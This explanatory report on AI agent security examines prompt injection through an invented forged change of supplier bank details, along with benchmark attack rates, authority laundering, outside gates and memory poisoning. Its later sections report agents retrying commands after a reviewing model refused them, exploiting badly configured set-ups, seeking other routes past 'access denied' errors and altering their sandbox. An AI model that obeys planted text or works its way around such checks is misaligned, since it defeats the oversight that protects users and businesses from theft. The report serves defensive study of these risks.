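# Separating what an AI agent may consider from what may drive its actions

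## How an AI agent reads, decides and acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs can change things outside the conversation. A chatbot can explain an invoice, but an agent can also find it in a mailbox, compare it with the company's records and pay it. To do this work, the agent has to read text that strangers wrote, and anything it reads can affect what it does next. This raises the question of whether information should meet a stricter standard before it can cause a payment or a deletion than before the agent may read and reason about it.

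### The agent loop

The model is only one part of an agent, and ordinary software does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a single request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a few facts about the computer it is running on and, last, the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, a request that software perform a named operation with given arguments (for example, run this command in this folder). Codex, not the model, carries out the operation, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model replies to the user, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

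A model's context is all the text it has available when it produces its next output: the instructions, the request, and the earlier tool calls and their results. Every model has a maximum context length, so when a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the program replaces the history with a shorter version and continues from there. A sentence from a web page can therefore stay in the context, as part of a summary, after the page's full text is gone.

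A more formal account of the same loop comes from a Microsoft team. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, reduce each step to a choice among querying the model, calling a tool and finishing with a reply. They treat a tool as a function that takes the present state of the outside world, together with some arguments, and returns a new state and a piece of text:

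(state, arguments) → (new state, result)

When an agent calls a tool, the result goes into the agent's context. The call can also change the state of the world outside the agent, which affects other people. A tool that only looks something up usually leaves that state unchanged. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, call such tools retrieval tools and distinguish them from execution tools, which write files, send emails or run commands.

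That division is slightly too simple, because a search of the public web can leave traces that outsiders observe. A more useful category is the consequential action, which is a tool call that changes outside state, discloses information or commits someone to something. A consequential action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unreasonable expense or effort.

In the simplest agents, the program makes whatever call the model requests. But Costa and colleagues note that the program decides whether to execute a requested call. A developer can therefore add a gate at that point, meaning software outside the model that allows or refuses a proposed action.

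### Why any text in the context can steer the next action

Each message in the context is labeled with a role, such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to give some roles more weight than others. But the program running the agent joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. The model produces tool calls the same way, so text from any message, not only the user's, can influence which action the agent takes.

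In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written sites would execute them. Programmers cured this by passing the user's entry to the database in a separate slot that the database never treats as a command. A language model has no such slot. Training and special markers can make a model less likely to obey text it should only read, but the underlying technology does not distinguish that text from instructions. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully remove the weakness, and advises developers to limit what the system can do.

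Prompt injection is text that someone places in content an agent reads so that the agent will act on that person's behalf. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The CV is untrusted content, as is anything else in or near the context that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered.

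Prompt injection against a chatbot usually led to a bad answer. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, argued at a conference in June 2026 that it can now set off a chain of real actions, because agents have tools (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A month later, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

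### An invented example: the Harlow Print invoice

In an invented example, an employee tells an agent, "Pay the supplier invoices that arrived this week." The agent has tools to search the company's mailbox, look up a supplier in the company's register and send a bank payment. One of the week's emails appears to come from Harlow Print. It contains an invoice for £1,840 and a notice that the firm's bank details have changed, with a new account number. The register still lists the old account. Nobody can recall a payment once the agent has sent it.

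In the basic loop, the job might go as follows. The request enters the context and the model calls the mailbox search. The program adds the emails it finds to the context, including Harlow Print's with the new account number. The model then calls the supplier register, and the program adds the old account number. The model's next output is a payment call with an amount, an account and a reference. No step in the loop checks which account number came from the company's own books and which came from an email that anyone could have sent. The model may well output a question about the conflict instead of the payment call, but that depends on a prediction that the email can influence.

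The agent needs the email to do its job, since the email contains the amount, the invoice number and the news that a payment is due. But the agent should not decide where to send the money based on the email alone. The new bank details may be correct, since firms do change banks. They may also be a mistake by a clerk at Harlow Print who pasted in the wrong number, or a forgery meant to steal the £1,840. The wording could be identical in each case, so the agent cannot tell them apart by reading the email more carefully. Paying the old account is not a safe default either, because Harlow Print may already have closed it if it has changed banks.

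A forged notice also need not contain any instructions. Kim and colleagues distinguish attacks that plant instructions in material an agent will retrieve from attacks that plant false data, such as attacker-supplied values for sensitive financial parameters. A forged change of bank details, written to steer an agent, is still prompt injection in the broad sense given above. But it looks like ordinary business mail, and a filter that searches for planted instructions would miss it.

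### AgentDojo and WASP

Much of the evidence on how well defences work comes from two public test suites, and neither contains quite this case.

The older suite, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates four workplaces: an office with email, calendar and file storage, a workspace on the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each holds mock data, which the agent reads and changes through tools. A user task is a legitimate request. In one bank task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, which is close to the Harlow Print job. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The suite places the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email or a web page.

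AgentDojo then runs every user task in a workplace against every attacker goal for that workplace. In the first release, the bank had 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which made 144 cases, and the four workplaces together had 629. The suite has since grown. Costa and colleagues used a version with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings. Researchers still use the suite, and the experiments in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four workplaces.

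The standard attack text is written as a message from the user. It addresses the model by name and tells it to carry out the attacker's task before the original one. Costa and colleagues chose a stronger variant, which assumes that the attacker knows the agent's tools and lists which ones to call. After each run, a short program checks the mock data to see whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker received the money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

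Because the suite crosses goals with tasks, an attacker's goal is generally independent of what the user asked for. A typical attack requires an extra action, but the Harlow Print forger only has to change one argument of a payment the user already wants. A defence could do well on AgentDojo and still let the agent send the £1,840 to the wrong account. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, giving the example of a hotel listing whose hidden text gets the hotel recommended. They point out that isolating the agent's tools would not stop this attack, because it alters a result without hijacking anything else.

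The other suite, *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), tests agents that operate a web browser. It uses working copies of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and the discussion forum Reddit, both filled with pages taken from the originals. The user asks for something easy, such as a thumbs-up on a GitLab issue or a comment on a Reddit post. The attacker can write issues, posts and comments, as any member of the site could, but cannot alter the page layout or see inside the agent. The 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on Reddit, include deleting the user's project, making the attacker an owner of it and changing the email address on the user's account.

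Two user tasks per site and two styles of injection bring the total to 84 cases. In the plain style, the attacker writes a post claiming that the agent must first visit a certain page and do something there to finish its task. In the other style, the attacker puts the instruction in the web address of a link. Evtimov and colleagues devised this style for agents that keep no record between steps and see only the current page, its address and the user's request. Such an agent no longer has an instruction it read on the previous page, but it can still see one in the address of the page the link opens.

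WASP gives the attacker realistic powers on realistic sites, but its user tasks are undemanding. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can upvote or comment on a post without reading any of the untrusted text to decide its next step. An agent that pays invoices does have to read untrusted text to decide what to do, so WASP is a poor guide to how much legitimate work a defence would obstruct in an accounts department.

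### Attack success rate and task completion rate

Attack success rate is the share of attack cases that succeed, but studies define success differently. Evtimov and colleagues report two rates. The end-to-end rate counts a case only if the final state of the site matches the attacker's goal. The intermediate rate counts any case in which the attack diverted the agent from the user's task, which a language model judges from the agent's reasoning and actions. In its most vulnerable configuration, OpenAI's o1 was diverted in 86% of cases and completed the attacker's goal in 17%.

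Evtimov and colleagues attributed the gap largely to the agents' lack of skill and called it "security through incompetence". Agents have become much more capable since early 2025, so the lower figure now offers little reassurance. Kolluri and colleagues use the same suite but count every diverted agent as a successful attack. This is more cautious, but it means their figures aren't comparable with WASP's end-to-end rates.

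Automatic scoring can also be wrong. When Costa and colleagues tested an undefended agent, AgentDojo recorded 160 successful attacks, of which they confirmed 152 by hand. With a gate in place, AgentDojo sometimes scored an attack as successful even though the gate had blocked the call. More importantly, the attack success rate covers only the attacks somebody tried. Debenedetti and colleagues made AgentDojo extensible because it is easy to build a defence against any one known attack, and an attack designed with the defence in mind is a harder test.

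Researchers report task completion rate alongside attack success rate, because an agent that refuses every request would stop every attack without completing any user tasks. This rate, which many papers call utility, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes correctly. Researchers measure it both with and without an attack, because injected text can disrupt the user's task even when the attacker gains nothing.

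Human help complicates this number, so Kolluri and colleagues use TCR@k, the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k human interventions per task. If the agent asks the employee only which Harlow Print account to use, gets an answer and pays correctly, the job counts towards TCR@1 but not TCR@0. Kolluri and colleagues object that earlier studies compared defended agents at TCR@0 with an undefended agent that had, in effect, unlimited approvals, which exaggerates how much the defence reduces task completion. No employee sat at the screen during their own tests, so they assumed in their count that a person would have approved each call a completed task needed.

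## The difference between considering information and acting on it

The Harlow Print agent may read the supplier's email but may not send money wherever the email directs. This rule is hard to state exactly because almost everything the agent does after reading the email depends on the email in some way. A language model does not keep facts and orders apart, so nobody can distinguish considering the email from acting on it by inspecting how the model reasons. A developer can, however, observe the tool calls the model requests.

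Information drives part of an action if changing the information could have changed that part. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies a similar test to tool calls, covering what could have influenced each value as well as where its characters came from. An agent merely considers information if the information can change its conclusions and its reply to the user, but not any consequential action.

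### Five ways information reaches an action

Information can inform a conclusion, as when the agent reads Harlow Print's notice and tells the employee that the email doesn't match the register. It can supply the content of an action, as when the agent copies the invoice number into the payment reference, or the target, which here is the account that receives the £1,840. It can also determine which action the agent takes. If the email ends with a request that customers update their records, the agent might edit the supplier register, although the employee asked only for payments. Information can also determine whether, when and how often the agent acts. For example, a reminder that wrongly lists the invoice as unpaid could cause a second payment.

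Content often does the least harm, since a wrong payment reference is only a nuisance, but this order is not a scale of danger. Santos-Grueiro points out that some content works as a command once it arrives. Database queries, code changes and configuration files all look like text, but they alter what a computer does. Even a comment on a web page can have effects, because some services run bots that carry out commands they find in comments.

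How much influence is legitimate depends on what the user asked for. The employee told the agent to pay the invoices that arrived this week, which lets incoming emails determine, within limits, whether payments happen. The agent could not do the job otherwise. This carries a risk, since a registered supplier could bill for paper it never delivered, and no rule about account numbers would stop that payment. But the employee did not let emails determine where a registered supplier's money goes, and the notice about new bank details would have to do that to take effect.

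### Relevance, truth, integrity and authority

People who say that an agent should or should not trust a piece of information often merge four properties. Relevance is whether the information bears on the task, and truth is whether it is correct. Integrity depends on whether an untrusted party could have written or altered the information. Authority is the right to settle a particular matter, such as which account receives a payment.

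Harlow Print's notice is relevant and may be true. It has low integrity, because anyone could have sent it, and it has no authority over the account number. The company's supplier register has both integrity and authority, but its entry for Harlow Print is wrong if the firm has changed banks. The company's holiday calendar has integrity, because only staff can edit it, and it may affect when a payment should go out, but it has no authority to approve one.

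A source has authority only over particular things. In Santos-Grueiro's scheme, an agent may use a file path from an error log as the file-path argument of a tool call once trusted software has validated the path. The agent may not use that path to choose the tool or to show that someone approved the change. The same sentence can therefore be acceptable in a comment but not in an approval field.

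Software can establish integrity without interpreting the text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a monitor that assigns each item an origin based on the channel it arrived on: a logged-in user, an approved tool, or anything else, which counts as untrusted. The monitor never infers origin from content, because an attacker controls the content. An outside email that begins "This is the finance director" therefore remains untrusted. Judging relevance or truth requires reading the text, and in an agent the model usually does that. A gate can therefore enforce rules about integrity and authority much more easily than rules about truth.

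Systems that fetch documents by their similarity to a question make it easy to mistake relevance for authority. If the agent searches the mailbox for "Harlow Print bank details", a forged notice about those details is likely to be the best match.

### Authority laundering

Santos-Grueiro uses the term authority laundering for what happens when a value that should serve only as evidence is used to select, approve, trigger or fill in a privileged action. In the main example, an automated service builds and tests a programmer's change to a program and logs the results. Outsiders can influence the log, because it may repeat text from code or packages they wrote. An agent investigating a failed build needs the log to find out which file failed, but the log should not determine which command the agent runs on the production database, count as approval of the change, increase the number of retries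 or trigger a second write to the live system.

The usual checks on a tool call miss this. Software that receives a call typically checks that the arguments have the right names and types, and "approved" is a valid entry in an approval field whether it came from a manager or from a log. Tracing where the call's text came from does not help much either. An agent picks its tools from a list the developer wrote, so the name of even the most dangerous tool is trusted text, but a stranger may have supplied the reason for picking it. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats the choice of tool as untrusted whenever untrusted text could have led to it.

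The Harlow Print agent could get the new account number past a gate that compares payments with the supplier register. It would only have to update the register from the email, which is a routine step, and then pay the account listed there. To prevent this, the company would have to treat an edit to the register as a consequential action too.

### Three hard cases

A true statement can come from a source without authority. Suppose Harlow Print really has changed banks and its emailed notice is accurate. The agent still may not pay the new account on the notice alone, even though the number is correct, because a rule that let only true notices through would require a way to detect truth, which the agent lacks. It can still believe the notice, report it and prepare the payment for someone to confirm. If the employee then phones Harlow Print on the number in the register and confirms the change,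 the agent pays the account in the email on the employee's authority.

A user may also say "do what this document says", which gives the document authority it did not have. Kolluri and colleagues designed an agent, Prudentia, for such cases. Their example is an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential action. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email, which means treating it as trusted from then on. One endorsement covers all ten actions. If the agent instead reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve each action separately.

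Endorsement is convenient, but it applies to the whole email, so if a stranger has slipped an eleventh item into the list and the user overlooks it, the endorsement covers that item too. A label also doesn't capture the limits of what the user meant. Someone who tells an agent to follow a list of office chores has not agreed to whatever the list might contain. Kolluri and colleagues recognised a similar problem with secrets. They considered letting users release private data in one step, just as users endorse untrusted data, but decided against it because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Prudentia instead asks the user about each such disclosure.

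In the third case, a genuine warning appears on an unknown page. Suppose the agent is looking up Harlow Print's address and finds an anonymous forum post saying that criminals took over the firm's email account last week. The post has neither integrity nor authority, but the agent would be foolish to ignore it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, separates the question of what to do from the question of whether to act now, and lists asking, monitoring, deferring and deliberately refraining as alternatives to acting. An agent that works for someone has a mandate, a revocable authorisation that sets out what it may do for that person. A mandate to pay invoices plausibly includes permission to stop and ask when something looks wrong. If so, the post gives the agent a reason to pause, and the mandate gives it the authority to do so. But the post could not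 authorise the agent to freeze the company's bank account or write to every other supplier, even if both would be sensible if the post were true.

Untrusted text should not always be able to stop an action. Someone who wanted to hurt Harlow Print could post a false warning and delay its payments for weeks. A gate would not prevent this, because it can only refuse actions the agent proposes and cannot restore one the agent has dropped.

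### The argument for two standards

Some products already hold reading and acting to different standards. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code, which makes read-only tool calls on its own but asks the user to approve the others. In their own design, the agent may always make calls without consequences. A consequential call normally goes ahead without a person only if the decision to make it came from a context free of untrusted text. The case for such arrangements rests on five premises:

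1. Reading costs little, and people can mostly undo its effects.
2. Keeping information out of the context loses what the task needs.
3. A wrong consequential action costs much.
4. Nobody can rely on the model to keep what it reads from steering it.
5. A check outside the model can do that job.

The first two premises support a lenient standard for reading, and the third supports a strict one for acting. The last two concern where to enforce the strict standard. If the fourth premise were false, developers could teach the model both standards and leave enforcement to it. If the fifth were false, they would have to control what the agent reads.

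A developer can undo an agent's reading by deleting the context and starting again, but nobody can recall the £1,840. Even so, text can do harm without giving any instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives two examples. Self-praise in a scientific paper can bias an agent that reviews it, and product reviews can lead a shopping agent to a poor purchase. The paper sets a demanding requirement that the agent's decision depend only on the parts of the text that matter to the task, so that no irrelevant manipulation changes it. A gate cannot test whether a decision meets this requirement, but the shopping agent's misjudgement costs money only when the agent buys something, and a stricter standard can still apply at that point. A gate helps less with the biased review, because the judgement is what the agent produces.

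The first premise also needs the word "mostly" because agents keep notes. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied agents that record in long-term memory what they may and may not do. In one set-up, a model updated the memory piece by piece, and its mistakes created false permission for up to 45.4% of the unauthorised requests, with no attacker involved. Once a false permission was in the memory, the acting model relied on it in 99.0% of trials. Deleting a context does not delete such a note, so writing to memory is closer to a consequential action than to reading.

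The second premise holds for tasks in which the next step depends on what the untrusted text contains, and much office work is of that kind. An agent cannot pay an invoice or work through an emailed to-do list, for example, unless something reads it. The premise does not hold for the WASP suite, whose tasks do not depend on the content of the untrusted text. Prudentia completed tasks there without any action that would have needed human approval. In such cases, an agent can keep untrusted text away from its planner without losing anything.

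The third premise seems to leave out the harm that refusing to act can do. If Harlow Print has closed its old account and the agent holds the payment for a week, the printer may stop deliveries. An agent that ignores a stranger's report of a security hole leaves the hole open. Refusing by mistake is often easier to repair than acting by mistake, since a company can send a late payment tomorrow but cannot get a stolen one back. But sometimes the delay is the error that can't be undone, and then the standard has to account for both harms and how likely each is. Consequential actions also vary a great deal. A mistaken thumbs-up on a web page does almost no harm, so it would make little sense to demand the same evidence for it as for a bank transfer.

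### Training a model to treat text as information

The fourth premise is the most disputed, and the case against it has grown stronger over the past year. An accounts clerk routinely reads demands from strangers without obeying them. If a model could learn to do the same, developers could let it read anything and would have less need for a gate.

Several methods aim to let a model use retrieved text without obeying instructions planted in it. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything that arrives through a tool. StruQ, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published the same year, uses reserved markers to separate the user's instructions from the retrieved text. Software strips those markers from the retrieved text so that an attacker cannot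 imitate them. The researchers then train the model on examples in which the retrieved text contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, a successor, trains the model to prefer an answer that serves the user over one that obeys the planted instruction, given the same input.

Developers can also mark untrusted text without retraining the model. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting and combines it with more careful standing instructions and software that detects attacks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

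OpenAI currently uses adversarial training. It built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train models to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. It resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, in which the instructions are planted in third-party content, so about two in every thousand succeeded. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks.

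Indirect attacks matter most for an agent that reads email, and models resist them less well than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, a rate roughly 75 times as high. One likely reason is that the agent cannot simply disregard third-party text that it needs to do its job. TechRepublic also notes that such percentages describe attempts in a company's test environments, so they do not give the probability of a breach in real use.

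The best result for the training view comes from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent, running Claude Opus 5, failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 5.5, reports similar or better performance on every prompt injection test it includes.

Agents look less secure when the attacker can try again. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect attacks whose goals include data theft and unauthorised financial transactions. The Decoder reports that with 15 attempts per scenario, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with the same number of attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each company chooses which attacks and safeguards its figures cover, so the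 figures are better evidence of one company's progress than of which company is ahead.

Older figures show how success accumulates. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the expected rate after n attempts would be

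1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

or about 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that the model was firm in some scenarios and weak in others. An average therefore says little about the particular job a company wants to hand over. A forger can also send as many emails as it likes, at almost no cost.

Resistance also varies with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

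Some of the lowest published attack success rates also depend on more than the model's training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* concerns Claude Opus 4.8, tested in May 2026. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the model alone and in 0.5% with added safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a system that may pass a request to an older model when a separate classifier blocks it, and the prompt injection tests include that fallback. The results therefore reflect several layers of a product and don't isolate what the model learned to ignore.

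Attackers are also improving. When OpenAI tested attacks on the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, so a model that looked safe after human testing could have been quite vulnerable. Researchers have defeated many defences of this kind by adapting their attacks to each one. Kolluri and colleagues conclude that trained and prompted defences offer no strong guarantee.

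A written policy on when to ask for permission can reduce an AI agent's unauthorised actions, but the agent has to apply the policy itself and may still take some. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, then repeated the tests with a confirmation policy, a text that tells the model when it must get the user's approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. It made less difference for GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, whose rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The tests are deliberately hard, so ordinary use should produce far fewer errors.

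Given these numbers, the fourth premise applies to fewer cases. A recent model's resistance may well be enough for drafting replies or sorting a mailbox. For irreversible payments, two successes per thousand attacks may be too many when attacks take almost no effort. The tests also mostly measure whether a model obeys planted instructions, and the forged notice need not contain any. A model could treat the whole email as information, as its developers intended, conclude that the supplier has a new account, and pay the thief.

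### A check outside the model

A gate can compare the account number in a payment call with the one in the register. It does not read the notice, so the wording cannot affect its decision. This makes it possible to prove things about a gate that nobody can prove about a model. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, information of untrusted origin may authorise a consequential action only if a set number of independent trusted parties vouch for it, or if the user freshly authorises that particular action. The paper describes a simplified system with such a gate, and this rule holds in all 3,270 states the system can reach.

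A real deployment has the same protection only if it meets the assumptions of the proof. Kolluri and colleagues say their guarantee depends on correct labels and policies. Santos-Grueiro adds that this kind of gate does not test quality, so a code change can have all the authority it needs and still be bad.

Poireault reports a more practical objection from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, who says that controls that worked for human operators can fail with agents. In some attacks, a list of permitted commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to contain it. Both are real failures, but they count against particular checks. The list check covered only whether a command was allowed in general, not who had chosen it or with what arguments. If an agent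 can rewrite its sandbox, the sandbox is not outside the agent's control in the sense the premise requires.

Agents may also try to get round a check. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model can block certain commands. OpenAI tested what happened after such a refusal. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured set-up. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. In a related test with barriers such as an "access denied" error, however, Astra looked for another way to finish the job in 19% of runs, and Sol did in 64%. A gate therefore has to cover every route to the same effect. If the Harlow Print agent cannot change an account number through the payment tool, it should not be able to do so by editing a file of scheduled payments.

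The hardest objection to answer is that when a gate refuses a payment, it usually passes the question to an employee, who may read the same forged notice and believe it. Santos-Grueiro accepts that text an agent copies only as evidence can still influence people, other programs and later agents that the gate doesn't control. But the employee, unlike the gate, can phone Harlow Print on the number in the register. The employee is more likely to do so if the approval request shows that the new account number came from an email and differs from the company's records. If the request shows only an amount and an "approve" button, the company is about as exposed to the forgery as it was when a clerk paid the invoices by hand.

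## What may enter an agent's context and memory

A gate on payments can stop the Harlow Print agent from paying the wrong account, but the supplier's email can still affect what the agent concludes. The gate also doesn't control the notes the agent keeps for later sessions, unless the developer treats memory writes as actions. A developer therefore needs one standard for what enters the context and another for what enters memory, even if both are more lenient than the standard for payments.

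### Four policies for admitting information

The simplest policy is to admit everything, as the basic agent loop does. The agent loses no information, but the model may give an account number from a stranger's email the same weight as one from the company's register.

A developer can instead admit everything and label each item, for example "outside email, sender unverified". The agent can still compare the notice with the register. A gate can use the label to block a payment, but within the context the label helps only if the model takes it into account.

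Under a third policy, the agent may use information only for stated purposes. The Harlow Print email could supply the amount and the invoice number, and it could prompt the agent to ask the employee a question, but it could not supply an account to pay. The weakness is that someone has to list the uses in advance. If software extracts only the amount and the invoice number, it drops a line saying that this invoice replaces last week's, and the agent may pay both.

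The last policy is exclusion. Text that never reaches the model cannot influence it, but the agent loses everything the text contained. Without the email, the agent cannot pay the invoice. If software removes only the notice about new bank details, the agent pays the old account and has no reason to ask whether the details have changed.

### How reading alone can do harm

Irrelevant text can make a model less accurate. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses the term "context rot" for the decline in performance when developers add information indiscriminately. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, found that the model's scores on factual questions fell by 30–40% when documents that did not contain the answer were added. After the model was trained on questions with irrelevant documents attached, the drop was only 10%.

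Extra text can also lead an agent to do extra work. *No More, No Less* (2026) covers command-line agents that encounter instructions that may look relevant to their task but are not part of it. Many finished the task but also carried out the stray instruction. They did so 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the instruction was next to a clue useful for the task. The notice about Harlow Print's bank details is similarly placed, because it arrives in the same email as an invoice the agent needs.

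Text can also bias a conclusion when nobody intends harm. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026) gave a model factual questions on which the user had a stored opinion or preference. The model answered 75.3% correctly without memories and 56.2% with the user's memories in the prompt.

Admitting information into an agent's context doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. In the hardest tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent's retrieved memories included the correct value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

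### Sorting memories before the model reads them

Liu and Ding's October 2026 study is the most direct test of what a stricter standard for entry achieves. They separate admission, or which memories enter the prompt, from presentation, or how those memories are worded and arranged in it. One of their examples is a stored note that the user has owned bitcoin since 2013. The note is useful if the user asks how to buy bitcoin, since the answer can skip the basics. It is only background if the user asks what to invest in, and irrelevant if the user asks about a CV.

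Their system works in three steps after it has retrieved the memories that may bear on a question:

1. A single model call receives the question, the recent conversation, any evidence supplied with the question and all the retrieved memories. It assigns attributes to each memory, such as whom it concerns, how well supported it is and whether it is still current. It also judges whether the question is about the user, another person or the world.
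2. Fixed code uses these attributes to place each memory in one of five channels: constraints to follow, personal preferences, views of the user that carry no authority, supporting context and uncertain context. The model has no say in this step.
3. The code removes any memory that qualifies for no channel. The prompt does not mention that anything is missing.

When a memory's status is unclear, the code keeps it as supporting context if it records a constraint or a current preference, and drops it if it records a belief or an unverified fact.

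A second version first splits each memory into parts. For example, it splits "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" into a preference, which may shape a recommendation, and a claim about battery life, which should not settle a factual question. The code then assigns each part one of five permitted uses or excludes it.

Liu and Ding tested both versions on four tasks from a public test suite, with 300 questions each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted the memories and wrote the answers, which a different model judged. They compared both versions with a prompt containing every retrieved memory and with a filter that admitted memories by their relevance to the question. The table gives the failure rate in each case.

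| Failure | All memories | Relevance filter | Sorted whole | Sorted in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a misconception in a factual answer | 45.2% | 45.5% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Using a preference where it does not apply | 33.3% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| Following a memory against the evidence | 91.7% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| Not using a preference that does apply | 14.7% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 20.0% |
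| All four tasks | 46.2% | 44.1% | 39.5% | 37.4% |

Sorting helped most with factual questions, where the relevance filter made no difference. A user's opinion about a subject is highly relevant to a question about that subject, so a relevance filter lets it in. In another test, every method admitted the same number of memory parts per question. The failure rate on factual questions was 23.3% with Liu and Ding's sorting, 31.7% with a random choice and 44.3% with the most relevant parts.

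The better version restored factual accuracy only to 75.9%, about what the model achieved with no memories. The memories helped little on these questions, and sorting them mostly limited the accuracy lost by using them.

Both versions reduced personalisation by failing more often to use a preference that applied. Accuracy on that task fell from 66.3% to 60.3% for the version that splits memories and to 57.0% for the other. Before the test, Liu and Ding had required the splitting version to reduce failures by at least 10 points overall without lowering accuracy on any task by more than 3 points. It missed both targets, reducing failures by 8.8 points and lowering accuracy on this task by 6.0 points.

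The sorting also depends on the model assigning the right attributes, because a rule in fixed code cannot correct a wrong one. In a separate test of finer distinctions, the system denied entry to only 8% of the memory parts that should have been restricted according to the reference answers, and classed 56% of them as ordinary context. Some of those reference answers may be debatable.

### Exclusion compared with labelling

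Liu and Ding also directly compared exclusion with labelling, using 200 cases in which a memory from one part of the user's life could leak into an answer about another. The model failed in 42.5% of cases when every memory stayed in the prompt, with a note on how much it should influence the answer and instructions to acknowledge the memories without adopting them. The failure rate fell to 25.0% when the notes and instructions were the same but software removed the memories with low influence scores.

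Rewording the headings had much less effect. When Liu and Ding put the same admitted memories under two sets of headings, the overall failure rates differed by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Memories that contradicted the evidence misled the model in 82–85% of cases under both sorting methods and both sets of headings. With no memories in the prompt, the model was never misled, so the sorting must have let most of the harmful memories through. But removing every memory also cut accuracy on the personalisation task to 1.0%.

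Labels look much more effective in a study of actions. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a stored claim that the user had neither made nor endorsed, then a task in which the claim could supply a value for a tool call. When the memory didn't mention its source, the models made the unauthorised call in 50.3% of cases. Naming the source in the memory's text reduced this only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label that stated the claim's authority reduced it to 5.8%, or to 2.7% when the text also named the source. With labels, the models completed 53.9% of the legitimate tasks, slightly more than without them.

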